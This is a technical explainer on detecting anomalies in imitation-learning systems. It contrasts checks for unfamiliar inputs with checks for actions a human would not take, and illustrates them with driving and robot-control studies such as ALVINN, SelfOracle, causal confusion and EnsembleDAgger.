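# Unfamiliar inputs and unhuman actions: two ways to detect anomalies in systems that imitate people

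## Two questions to ask of an imitator: is the situation new, and would a person do this?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm by remote control while software records each situation and what the person did in it. A model is then trained to produce similar actions in similar situations. The people recorded are called demonstrators, and the system that copies them is called an imitator. The approach suits tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

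Anyone monitoring an imitator can run two checks. An input check raises an alarm when the current situation is unlike those in the demonstrations, regardless of what the imitator does. An output check raises an alarm when a demonstrator would be unlikely to take the imitator's action in that situation. The two checks need different models and miss different failures.

### Behavioural cloning

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides imitation learning into methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that first infer the goal behind it. Direct replication is called behavioural cloning. An early success was ALVINN, a road-driving neural network from Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It had 30 by 32 input units for the camera image, a single hidden layer of five units, and 30 output units for the possible driving actions.

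Cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of training that teaches a program to label photographs. The data are pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the action the demonstrator took in it. The model is a policy π(a|s), which gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to lower the average, over all recorded pairs, of

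−log π(a|s).

This penalty is near zero when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a common alternative is the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

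People respond to more than the present instant. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this on 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Their model predicted a demonstrator's action best from the observation ten steps earlier, and worse from the current one. The situation s should therefore include recent history as well as the current view, because a monitor that uses only a single frame may wrongly predict what a person would do next.

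### How small errors lead to situations nobody demonstrated

An imitator's actions help determine what it faces next, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph still receives the next one from the same collection. If a policy trained to imitate human drivers drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its next camera image shows the road from half a metre too far over. Careful demonstrators rarely drove there, so the policy has seen few examples of what to do and is more likely to err again.

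*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how many mistakes an imitator makes. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert reaches, and the task lasts T steps, its expected number of mistakes when it runs on its own can be as high as T²ε. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that T is squared because at each of the T steps the policy has some chance of entering an unfamiliar situation, and it may then keep making mistakes for the rest of the run, which can be up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes per run, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

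More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track the kart can fall off. The controller did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were all much alike and contained few recoveries from bad positions. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned controller often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so the data had no examples of getting free. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track.

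The quadratic figure is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic penalty above can keep error from growing with the length of the task. The conditions include a fixed range for the total reward, a limit on the complexity of the policies considered, and that the expert's own policy is among them. That last condition may matter a great deal. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) showed error growing strongly with task length, and comparison with Foster's results suggested that this was due more to policies that could not represent the expert than to a shortage of data.

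The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator's error, relative to its error on the demonstrations, grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in systems that damp out small disturbances. Demonstrations that spread widely over the possible situations avoid the problem. More complex policies can also help, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, and Lazzati and colleagues found that such policies reduce compounding errors in robot control.

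An imitator can also reach an unfamiliar situation without having done anything unusual. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, list the ways agents reach unfamiliar states in a related field, offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a fixed log of past behaviour. The agent's own odd actions may take it into states that are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data. But a run may also start in such a state, chance may lead there after a series of ordinary actions, or the environment may change. An imitator trained in summer and switched on in snow is in a new situation before it acts. In the drift towards the kerb, the imitator's actions lead to the new situation. Even there, a check on its outputs may miss the problem, because each steering error can be small enough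 for a person to have made it, and only the accumulated displacement looks strange.

### Splitting surprise in two

Let p(s, a) be the probability that a demonstrator is in situation s and takes action a. The chain rule of probability splits it into two factors:

p(s, a) = p(s) p(a|s).

The factor p(s) measures how common the situation is in the demonstrations, and p(a|s) measures how common the action is among demonstrators in that situation. Information theory defines the surprise of an event as the negative logarithm of its probability. Since logarithms turn products into sums,

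−log p(s, a) = −log p(s) − log p(a|s).

The term −log p(s) is input novelty. The term −log p(a|s) is action deviation. A monitor that scores only the joint probability adds them together and loses the distinction, as two cases show (with natural logarithms):

| | p(s) | p(a\|s) | p(s, a) | Input novelty | Action deviation | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common situation, rare action | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
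| Rare situation, common action | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 7.8 | 0.7 | 8.5 |

The totals are equal, so any threshold on joint surprise flags both cases or neither. But only the rare action in the common situation is unhuman behaviour, because just one demonstrator in a thousand would do it. In the rare situation, half of all demonstrators would do what the imitator did.

The overall frequency of an action, p(a), can't replace its probability in a given situation. Hard braking is fairly common in any large record of driving, but it is very odd on an empty motorway. Zhou and colleagues similarly define OOD actions as actions that the logged policy does not choose in a specific state, so an action can be OOD in one state even if it appears elsewhere in the log.

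Statisticians call the general problem conditional or contextual anomaly detection. A doctoral thesis, *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026), defines it as the search for unusual values of some variables given the values of the others. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for records that are unusual as a whole. *Out of Context* (2026) argues that most existing detectors still fit a single reference distribution to data from mixed operating conditions, although the same observation can be normal in one condition and abnormal in another.

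*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) applies conditional surprise to real traffic. The researchers, who work at the self-driving car company Waymo, use a model that predicts where a vehicle will be from the lane layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of the vehicles around it. Their measures then score the movement that follows. They tested these on recordings of a car that suddenly cut in front of its neighbour and a car that braked to a stop partway through a right turn. They also devised new measures, because plain surprise works less well for continuous quantities such as position than for discrete options. For a continuous quantity, p is a density whose logarithm shifts with the unit of measurement, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

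### Four combinations

A situation can be familiar or unfamiliar, and an action can be human-like or unhuman, which gives four combinations. The driving examples below assume that the imitator was trained on demonstrations from ordinary motorway traffic.

| Situation | Action | Example | Which check should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Human-like | In steady traffic, the car keeps its lane and its distance | Neither |
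| Familiar | Unhuman | On a clear road, the car stops dead in the middle lane | Output check |
| Unfamiliar | Human-like | A mattress lies in the lane; the car slows and steers round it | Input check |
| Unfamiliar | Unhuman | A mattress lies in the lane; the car speeds up towards it | Both |

The bottom row is harder than it looks because there are few or no records of what people do in an unfamiliar situation, so any estimate of p(a|s) is an extrapolation. The thesis on conditional anomalies calls such cases isolated points. Suppose a model estimates the density of the present situation as 10⁻⁹ among cases where drivers braked and 10⁻¹² among cases where they did not. Both numbers are practically zero, and either could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If drivers brake half the time overall, Bayes' theorem still gives a 99.9 percent probability of braking, so a car that fails to brake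 looks very unhuman on almost no evidence.

The goal in the thesis is therefore to give isolated points a low anomaly score, whatever the action. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) likewise argues that a detector should ignore an object if only its context is unusual. This is sensible for searching a database for strange decisions, but it leaves a gap in supervising an imitator, because a cloned policy is least reliable in unfamiliar situations and only an input check covers them.

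The easiest way to estimate p(a|s) is to use the imitator's own policy, which is already an estimate of what demonstrators do. But the imitator also selects its actions from that policy. If training has gone wrong and the policy gives a high probability to stopping dead on a clear motorway, the stop will also score as unsurprising. An output check therefore needs another standard, such as a model of human behaviour fitted separately from the imitator. Even that model can have the same errors if it is trained on the same sparse data.

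### Deviation, uncertainty and failure

Policy uncertainty is the spread or instability of the imitator's own proposed actions, and it is easy to confuse with how far those actions are from human ones. In the mattress example, if half of all drivers pass on the left and half on the right, a faithful imitator splits its probability evenly. Its entropy, the average surprise of its own actions, is 0.69, and either choice is perfectly human. A badly trained imitator might instead put 0.99 on driving straight into the mattress and 0.01 on one alternative, which gives an entropy of about 0.06. If one driver in a thousand would drive straight on, the action deviation is 6.9. A monitor of policy uncertainty would therefore flag the faithful imitator rather than the dangerous one.

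The robot monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions as warning signs. It measures uncertainty with entropy rather than variance to allow for tasks with several valid solutions. This removes some false alarms, but the score still measures how spread out the policy's actions are, not whether a person would take them.

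Task failure is separate from both questions. An imitator that copies people well will fail as they do. Santana notes that human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, so even perfect imitation can perform badly. An output check should not flag these errors. But if it took reaction time into account, it would flag a car that braked a twentieth of a second after a child stepped into the road, because no human driver could react that fast, even though the car responded well.

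Deviation is useful evidence of failure only to the extent that the two occur together, which has to be tested by experiment. *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (2026), on hospital software, cautiously states the belief that unusual decisions "may often correspond" to errors in managing patients. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trains a robot monitor only on successful runs and looks for signals that correlate with failure. This approach is appealing because failures are varied and hard to collect, but the monitor may mistake a harmless novelty for a fault.

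### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The true-positive rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is one minus that. The true-negative rate is the share of sound cases that trigger no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is one minus that. Depending on the experiment, a failure may be a crash, a dropped object or an action that an expert judges to be wrong. Rates from different experiments are comparable only if they count the same kind of failure.

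Suppose an imitator makes 1,000 runs and fails in 50. A monitor raises an alarm in 40 of the failures and in 95 of the 950 successful runs. Its true-positive rate is 80 percent and its true-negative rate is 90 percent, but 95 of its 135 alarms, about 70 percent, are false. If failures were rarer and both rates stayed the same, an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, so a true-positive rate means little without the true-negative rate. Combining the checks involves the same trade-off. If the operator keeps both thresholds fixed and acts on an alarm from either check, the combination catches at least as many failures as either check alone, but also raises at least as many false alarms.

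## Driving networks that check whether the road looks familiar

ALVINN produced a steering direction for any picture, even one of a road unlike those it was trained on. To tell when to trust the steering, its developer, Pomerleau, trained the network to rebuild the camera image as well as to steer, and took a poor reconstruction as a sign that the road was unfamiliar (*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, 1992).

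Pomerleau added a second set of output units, one for each unit of the 30 by 32 input image, which drew on the same small hidden layer as the steering outputs. A person then drove for about three minutes, over a quarter to half a mile of road, while the camera supplied several hundred images. Training adjusted the network so that the steering outputs matched the person's steering and the new outputs matched the input image.

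A few hidden units cannot store 960 separate values. They come to encode what recurs in the training images, such as the position and orientation of road edges and lane markings. On a road with a different number of lanes these features fit badly, and the reconstruction differs from the real image. Pomerleau measured the match with the correlation coefficient between the image I and its reconstruction R:

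ρ(I, R) = (mean(IR) − mean(I) × mean(R)) / (σ_I × σ_R).

Here IR is the unit-by-unit product of the two images, and σ is the standard deviation of an image's values. The novelty score is 1 − ρ. Pomerleau preferred correlation to plain distance because correlation isn't affected by overall brightness and contrast, which can differ between an image and its reconstruction even on a familiar road.

He tested the score on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. At each point he also recorded the steering error, the difference between the curvature the network chose and the curvature a person chose. The score and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92, so on this stretch input novelty predicted deviation from human steering very well. But the route suited the method, because the network steered accurately on the one-lane part, and novelty and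 mistakes both appeared with the fork and the second lane. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the score would detect mistakes on a familiar road.

Pomerleau used the score to control the car's speed, so that it drove faster when the reconstruction was better. If a rough map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in the score confirmed that the car had reached it. He also ran networks trained on different kinds of road in parallel and let the one with the best reconstruction steer. This system drove the test vehicle on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Because each network's score does not depend on the others, the scores can also show that none of the networks suits the current road.

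Pomerleau explained that the method works because the network has few hidden units and trains on a narrow range of situations. With more units or more varied training, a network might rebuild an unfamiliar road accurately and still steer badly on it. Later work on larger networks supports this concern. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) found that reconstruction error alone was not enough to measure novelty, and added a measure of distance from the training data.

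### Reconstruction error in later monitors

An autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild its input through a narrow middle layer. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used one to decide when a robot should rely on its learned navigation. If the autoencoder rebuilt the scene badly, the robot went back to a cautious, pre-programmed behaviour and collected new training data. In familiar kinds of places, the robot travelled 50 percent faster than it would have with the cautious behaviour alone.

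In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (2018), Amini, Schwarting and colleagues returned to Pomerleau's design, which combines steering and reconstruction in one network, and trained their network on video from a full-sized car. The network represents each image by a set of probability distributions, from which it can draw many slightly different reconstructions. The novelty score divides the error at each pixel by how much the reconstructions vary there, so an error counts for more where the reconstructions vary little. The score flagged over 97 percent of frames from a time of day absent from the training data, and every camera malfunction. These rates measure only novelty detection, so flagging a frame from a new time of day counts as a success even if the network steers well in it.

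*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) is the best early source on how well a monitor predicts actual crashes. Its monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder separate from the driving network, so it needs no access to the network's workings. Stocco and colleagues recorded the autoencoder's reconstruction errors during normal driving, fitted a probability distribution to them, and set the alarm threshold at the level that only a chosen share of normal errors should exceed. Averaging the error over recent frames kept a single odd image from triggering an alarm.

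The test covered three driving networks on three simulated tracks, in sunshine like that of the training data and in seven other conditions that combined darkness, rain, snow and fog. The monitor had to raise the alarm more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, the best version caught 405 of 526 failures, or 77 percent. It also raised 1,027 false alarms in the changed conditions, in 11.9 percent of the uneventful stretches of driving, so about 72 percent of its alarms there were false. In familiar sunshine the false-alarm rate was 4.6 percent. A stricter threshold cut false alarms in changed conditions to 5.2 percent, but the monitor caught 56 percent of failures. The researchers also rebuilt an older input check, DeepRoad, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of stored training images. It caught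 33 percent of failures at a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent.

Many of SelfOracle's false alarms correctly detected unfamiliar conditions, such as rain, and counted as false only because the car coped. But the benchmark favoured input checks in one respect. Stocco and colleagues chose driving networks that could complete several laps in normal conditions without crashing, so nearly all the failures came from strange weather. They had few opportunities to see how the monitor performs when a network drives badly in normal conditions.

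### Faulty driving in familiar sunshine

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) ran that test in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, applying SelfOracle to 265 failures from three sets of simulations. Two sets changed the weather, severely or mildly. The third kept the sunny weather of the training data but used deliberately faulty driving networks, for example ones that were inadequately trained. The table gives averages for warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

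| Source of the failures | Share of failures caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 95% | 72% |
| Milder weather | 84% | 44% |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 57% | 65% |

SelfOracle checks only the view of the road, but it caught 41 percent of the last kind of failure three seconds ahead, 49 percent two seconds ahead and 82 percent one second ahead. As in the drift towards the kerb, a car about to leave the road already has an unfamiliar view of it. The increase close to the failure therefore probably means that SelfOracle detected the results of bad steering, when little room remained to correct it. A score based on disagreement among 50 copies of the driving network caught 93 percent of the same failures.

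Recent driving monitors use more than the camera image. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to predict failures from the internal signals of several parts of a driving system, then searches in simulation for scenarios where its predictions are wrong. But access to internal signals may be less valuable than it sounds. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) compared monitors by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. For a network that plans the car's path, a monitor trained on the network's internal state reached 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For a network that maps the lanes, a monitor of the finished map reached 0.825, while one that read the internal state reached 0.780.

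Advani's figures show that the system's visible behaviour contains a good deal of information about its failures that a monitor using only the camera image misses. But Advani's monitors trained on labelled failures, which SelfOracle does not use, so the figures do not show how well a reconstruction monitor would do on the same task. They also do not separate the planned path from the car's motion, and fast driving alone may make large planning errors more likely.

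### Causal confusion

Bad driving on familiar roads can come from random training faults, but it can also come from imitation itself, even when the demonstrations are excellent. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. Mistaking an effect of braking for its cause in this way is called causal confusion.

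The mistake barely raises the error in training. Suppose the log has ten frames per second and a driver brakes for three seconds. The brake light is off in the first of those 30 frames and on in the other 29, so an imitator that brakes only when the light is on gets 29 right. On the road, though, it has to start braking by itself, and it never does because the light stays off until it brakes.

An input check helps little here. When a driver would first brake, the camera shows a pedestrian ahead and an unlit indicator, exactly as in the demonstrations. A second later the pedestrian is much closer and the light is still off. That combination is new, but the light takes up only a few pixels, so the reconstruction error may barely change until the pedestrian is dangerously close. An output check could catch the failure at once, since most people would be braking. But it needs a model of human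 driving that has learned to respond to the pedestrian, and a model fitted to the same images could learn the same shortcut and rate driving on as normal.

De Haan and colleagues tested for the effect on five standard control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. They trained pairs of imitators with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One imitator in each pair could also see the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the imitators predicted the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations with almost no error. But when the imitators had to act, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

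The same pattern appears without a planted cue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path. The version with the record had a better validation score (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better) but about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Amini and colleagues gave their network single images because networks that used a sequence did well on test data but then drifted off the road in a real car. Human models face a similar problem because they need some history, but that history includes the person's previous actions, and copying those is an easy way to predict the next one. A low prediction error on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a human model will detect a wrong action.

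De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every guess about which inputs matter (2ⁿ guesses for n inputs). The learner then narrows down the guesses, either by acting on different ones and comparing the total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the guesses lead to different actions. On the hopping robot and a simple car task, acting in the environment identified the true causes within tens of runs. Asking the expert also helped there, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it did not work on the Atari games.

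### The stopped car that stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a form of causal confusion in city driving. Their imitator received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. It needed the speed to judge when to accelerate or brake. The demonstrator was a program with full knowledge of the simulated town. When the demonstrator's car was stopped at a red light, it was almost always still stopped a moment later, so the imitator learned to associate low speed with staying off the throttle. As a result, it stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

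Their benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes at each of three levels of traffic. A run fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. The imitators trained in one town and drove there and in a second town, in familiar and unfamiliar weather. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia when the car stood still, without applying the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

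The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. On the empty streets of the new town in new weather, an imitator trained on 10 hours of driving ran out of time in 4 percent of runs and succeeded in 91 percent. With 100 hours, it ran out of time in 42 percent and succeeded in 55 percent. Not every timeout was due to inertia. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety, because most of the additional hours repeat common behaviour, including waiting, and strengthen the false association. In the training town, the same increase in data raised timeouts on empty streets only from 1.3 to 2.3 percent, so unfamiliar surroundings evidently made the problem worse. An input check might well raise an alarm in the new town, but it would do so for the cars that reached their destination as well as for those that got stuck.

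The researchers partly fixed this by training the imitator's vision network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that the imitator would rely less on the speedometer. In the new town and new weather, its success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

Later researchers have worked on particular versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat their previous action, and its method needs only recorded demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary a system's starting state to find which observations to hide from the imitator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked, on the reasoning that people look at what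 they are responding to. But according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another. The only general remedy it identifies is to keep asking the expert, as DAgger does, which is expensive. It also lists similar failures in robot arms, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

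The same paper notes that the diagnosis is disputed, since some earlier work blamed these failures on a shift in the imitator's inputs caused by its own actions. Input checks look for such shifts, but in the inertia problem the shift is mostly in duration, which a check that scores one image at a time cannot measure. A stationary car, a green light and an empty junction are each familiar, and they occur together every time a driver is about to pull away, so only the length of the wait is unusual.

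An output check that scores one action at a time fails for a related reason, which is that people stay stopped all the time. Suppose drivers wait 30 seconds at a typical red light and the log has ten frames per second. Then 299 of the 300 decisions made at a standstill are to stay stopped. A human model that looked only at speed would give staying stopped a probability of 0.997 and an action deviation of 0.003. Even a model that took account of the green light would not flag any single frame, because drivers take a moment to react. If it gave a driver at a green light a 20 percent chance of setting off in any tenth of a second, each further tenth spent waiting would have a probability of 0.8 and a deviation of only 0.22.

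Over eight seconds, however, 80 such deviations add up to about 18, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 55 million. An output check that sums evidence over many actions could therefore detect the stuck car well before the eight seconds ended. Summing helps only if the human model accounts for the green light. The model that uses only speed gives 80 consecutive decisions to stay stopped a combined probability of 77 percent, so the car could sit at the junction for a long time without triggering an alarm.

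## A novice that may act only when it is confident and close to the expert

An output check needs a standard for what a demonstrator would do, which the driving monitors lacked. But while an imitator is in training, the demonstrator may be available to ask. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) used the demonstrator in *EnsembleDAgger* to test an input check and an output check side by side. They wanted a half-trained imitator, which they call the novice, to practise controlling a machine without driving it into a dangerous state.

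### The training loop and its two rules

DAgger, the method that kept Ross and colleagues' kart on its track, works in rounds called epochs. At each step, either the novice or the expert controls the machine, but DAgger always adds the expert's action to the training data. The novice needs some turns in control so that the data cover its mistakes, but some of those mistakes could wreck the machine. The original DAgger chooses who acts at random, regardless of what the novice is about to do, and makes the novice more likely to act with each epoch.

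Menda and colleagues replaced the coin flip with two conditions. The discrepancy rule compares the novice's action with the expert's:

‖ā_nov − a_exp‖² ≤ τ.

The novice here is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task, and ā_nov is the average of their proposed actions. The doubt rule limits the variance of those proposals:

σ²_nov ≤ χ.

The novice acts only if both conditions hold. Otherwise the expert takes that step.

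The discrepancy rule is an output check. The doubt rule also uses the novice's outputs, but it works as an input check because of how the networks learn. Training pushes all the networks towards the expert's action in situations the expert has labelled, so they agree there. Elsewhere the data do not constrain them, and networks that started from different random weights tend to disagree. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on eight points from a wavy curve. The spread of the networks' predictions looked much like that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

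This works only if the expert nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, which Menda and colleagues assume. If demonstrators act differently in the same situation, as in the mattress example, the networks may disagree even when that situation appears many times in the training data.

The two rules fail in different ways. In this invented example, five networks propose steering angles between −1 and 1, and both thresholds are 0.01.

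| Case | Proposals | Expert | Discrepancy | Doubt | Which rule stops the novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-learned situation | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | Neither |
| Chance agreement | −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.34 | Doubt rule |
| Shared mistake | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | −0.30 | 0.64 | 0.00004 | Discrepancy rule |

In chance agreement, the networks' proposals differ widely, but their average happens to fall close to the expert's action. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) tested an earlier version of the method on a running robot and a simulated car. That version handled chance agreement with a single rule. It drew many proposals from one network by randomly switching off some of its units, and let the novice act only if enough of the proposals fell close to the expert's action.

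### Equal freedom on a pendulum

Menda and colleagues first compared the rules on a simulated pendulum. Its state is just an angle and a speed, so they could map every state in which each rule would let the novice act. The expert was a mathematical control law that brings the pendulum to a balance point. The motor has limited strength, so the expert can do this only from some states, and a run that leaves those states fails.

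A rule can look safe just because it rarely lets the novice act. The researchers therefore gave the novice control in the same share of states under both rules. They increased this share each epoch and solved for the values of τ and χ that would match it exactly.

The doubt rule let the novice act close to the states that the expert had labelled. The novice carried the pendulum to the edge of these familiar states, where the expert took over and supplied new labels. The discrepancy rule let the novice act in states scattered across the state space, including dangerous regions where the novice's learned function happened to cross the expert's control law. It also blocked the novice in many familiar states, so the novice seldom left the expert's usual path and its data were little better than ordinary demonstrations. The novice trained under the doubt rule learned to balance the pendulum from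 a much larger set of states.

Acting in agreement with the expert can still be dangerous, because the rule allows the novice's action to differ somewhat from the expert's. The motor's torque runs from −1 to 1, and a threshold of τ = 0.1 lets the novice be off by 0.32, almost a third of full strength. An error of that size may be harmless near the balance point but let the pendulum fall where the expert can only just recover it, so no single τ suits both places.

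A further test fixed the thresholds in advance, as an engineer would have to, and repeated six epochs of training 30 times. The doubt rule, with χ = 0.001, had no failures. The discrepancy rule had failures at τ = 0.1 and fewer at the stricter τ = 0.05, but the stricter setting slowed learning. This comparison was less even because the discrepancy rule let the novice act in a region many times larger, which may account for some of its failures. But strictness alone would not explain why the doubt rule also produced a better novice while giving it less control.

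### The trade-off on a running robot

The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 18 numbers describing its state and six describing its action. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning, and the novice was an ensemble of five networks. Training lasted seven epochs, each adding one run of at most 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and five pairs of thresholds for the two rules combined, and repeated every setting 100 times.

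The researchers measured how well the novice ran alone and how well the novice and expert ran together during training. HalfCheetah has no clear-cut failure, so they used a drop in the joint score as a proxy for danger. For any given loss in the joint score, the doubt rule produced a better novice than the discrepancy rule did. Applying both rules was always more cautious than applying either one alone, and it improved the joint score. At one pair of thresholds, τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05, it also produced a slightly better novice than the doubt rule alone. They tested only pairs with a fixed ratio of τ to χ, so a better combination may exist.

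In both experiments the expert was a program that could be queried at every step, so the discrepancy rule was an output check with a perfect reference, better than any separate human model could be. It still performed worse, which is evidence against using one fixed tolerance everywhere. The result is weaker evidence about monitors for imitators that have finished training, because the experiments also rewarded a rule for leading the novice to useful training data, which a deployed monitor doesn't have to do.

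### Familiar situations that are not safe

Menda and colleagues point out that the doubt rule allows an arbitrarily large deviation from the expert in a sufficiently familiar state, because it doesn't compare the novice's action with the expert's. The shared mistake in the table, for example, passes with almost no doubt. Causal confusion could easily produce such a case, since networks trained on the same demonstrations may all learn the same shortcut. Adding the discrepancy rule limits the deviation even where the novice is confident.

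The doubt rule also assumes that familiar states are safe. An expert who keeps a margin from danger will rarely visit states near a failure, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. The researchers' own counterexample is a bottleneck state, where the expert often has to pass close to danger to reach the goal. A narrow doorway is very familiar to a robot that goes through it all day, but a small steering error will still make the robot hit the frame.

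*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) addresses a related problem by checking the input more directly. Its method measures the distance from the novice's state to the fifth-nearest state in the expert's data, and requests a label from the expert if the distance is large. On a double pendulum, it needed 3.4 percent as many labels as DAgger, compared with 10 percent for the ensemble method. On a one-legged hopping robot, it needed 36.7 percent, more than the 27.6 percent for ThriftyDAgger, which adds an estimate of risk to ensemble disagreement. The hopping expert usually fell after a few hops, so its data mixed good states with states on the way to a fall, and closeness to the data was a less reliable sign of whether the novice needed help.

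### Predicting deviation when the expert is absent

Asking the expert at every step takes a lot of work if the expert is a person, and is impossible once the imitator works alone. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), which introduced the discrepancy threshold, had already offered a way to avoid asking. Its method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network, the safety policy, to predict whether the driving network's steering will differ from the expert's by more than the threshold. The safety policy learns from situations where the expert's action is known, and can then make predictions without asking the expert.

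The researchers tested it in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. The program received the positions of the other cars, while the driving network received only a camera image. They set τ at 0.0025, corresponding to a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, and about 22 percent of the initial training examples exceeded it. A driving network trained only on demonstrations could not manage the test tracks by itself. When the safety policy decided when to hand control to the expert, the network and expert together drove the tracks perfectly, with the expert in control 7.11 percent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 percent in traffic.

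The safety policy may not have learned to recognise bad steering itself. It receives the driving network's internal features for the current image, not the proposed action. Because the driving network always steers the same way for the same image, a predictor could in principle infer the action and assess it. But the sample images it flagged mostly showed other cars or the start of a sharp curve, which suggests that it simply learned which kinds of road the driving network handles badly. That is useful, though it may miss a new kind of mistake on an easy road. Zhang and Cho also left braking out of their measure of deviation, so a car that steered correctly but failed to brake for a stationary lorry would not have counted as deviating.

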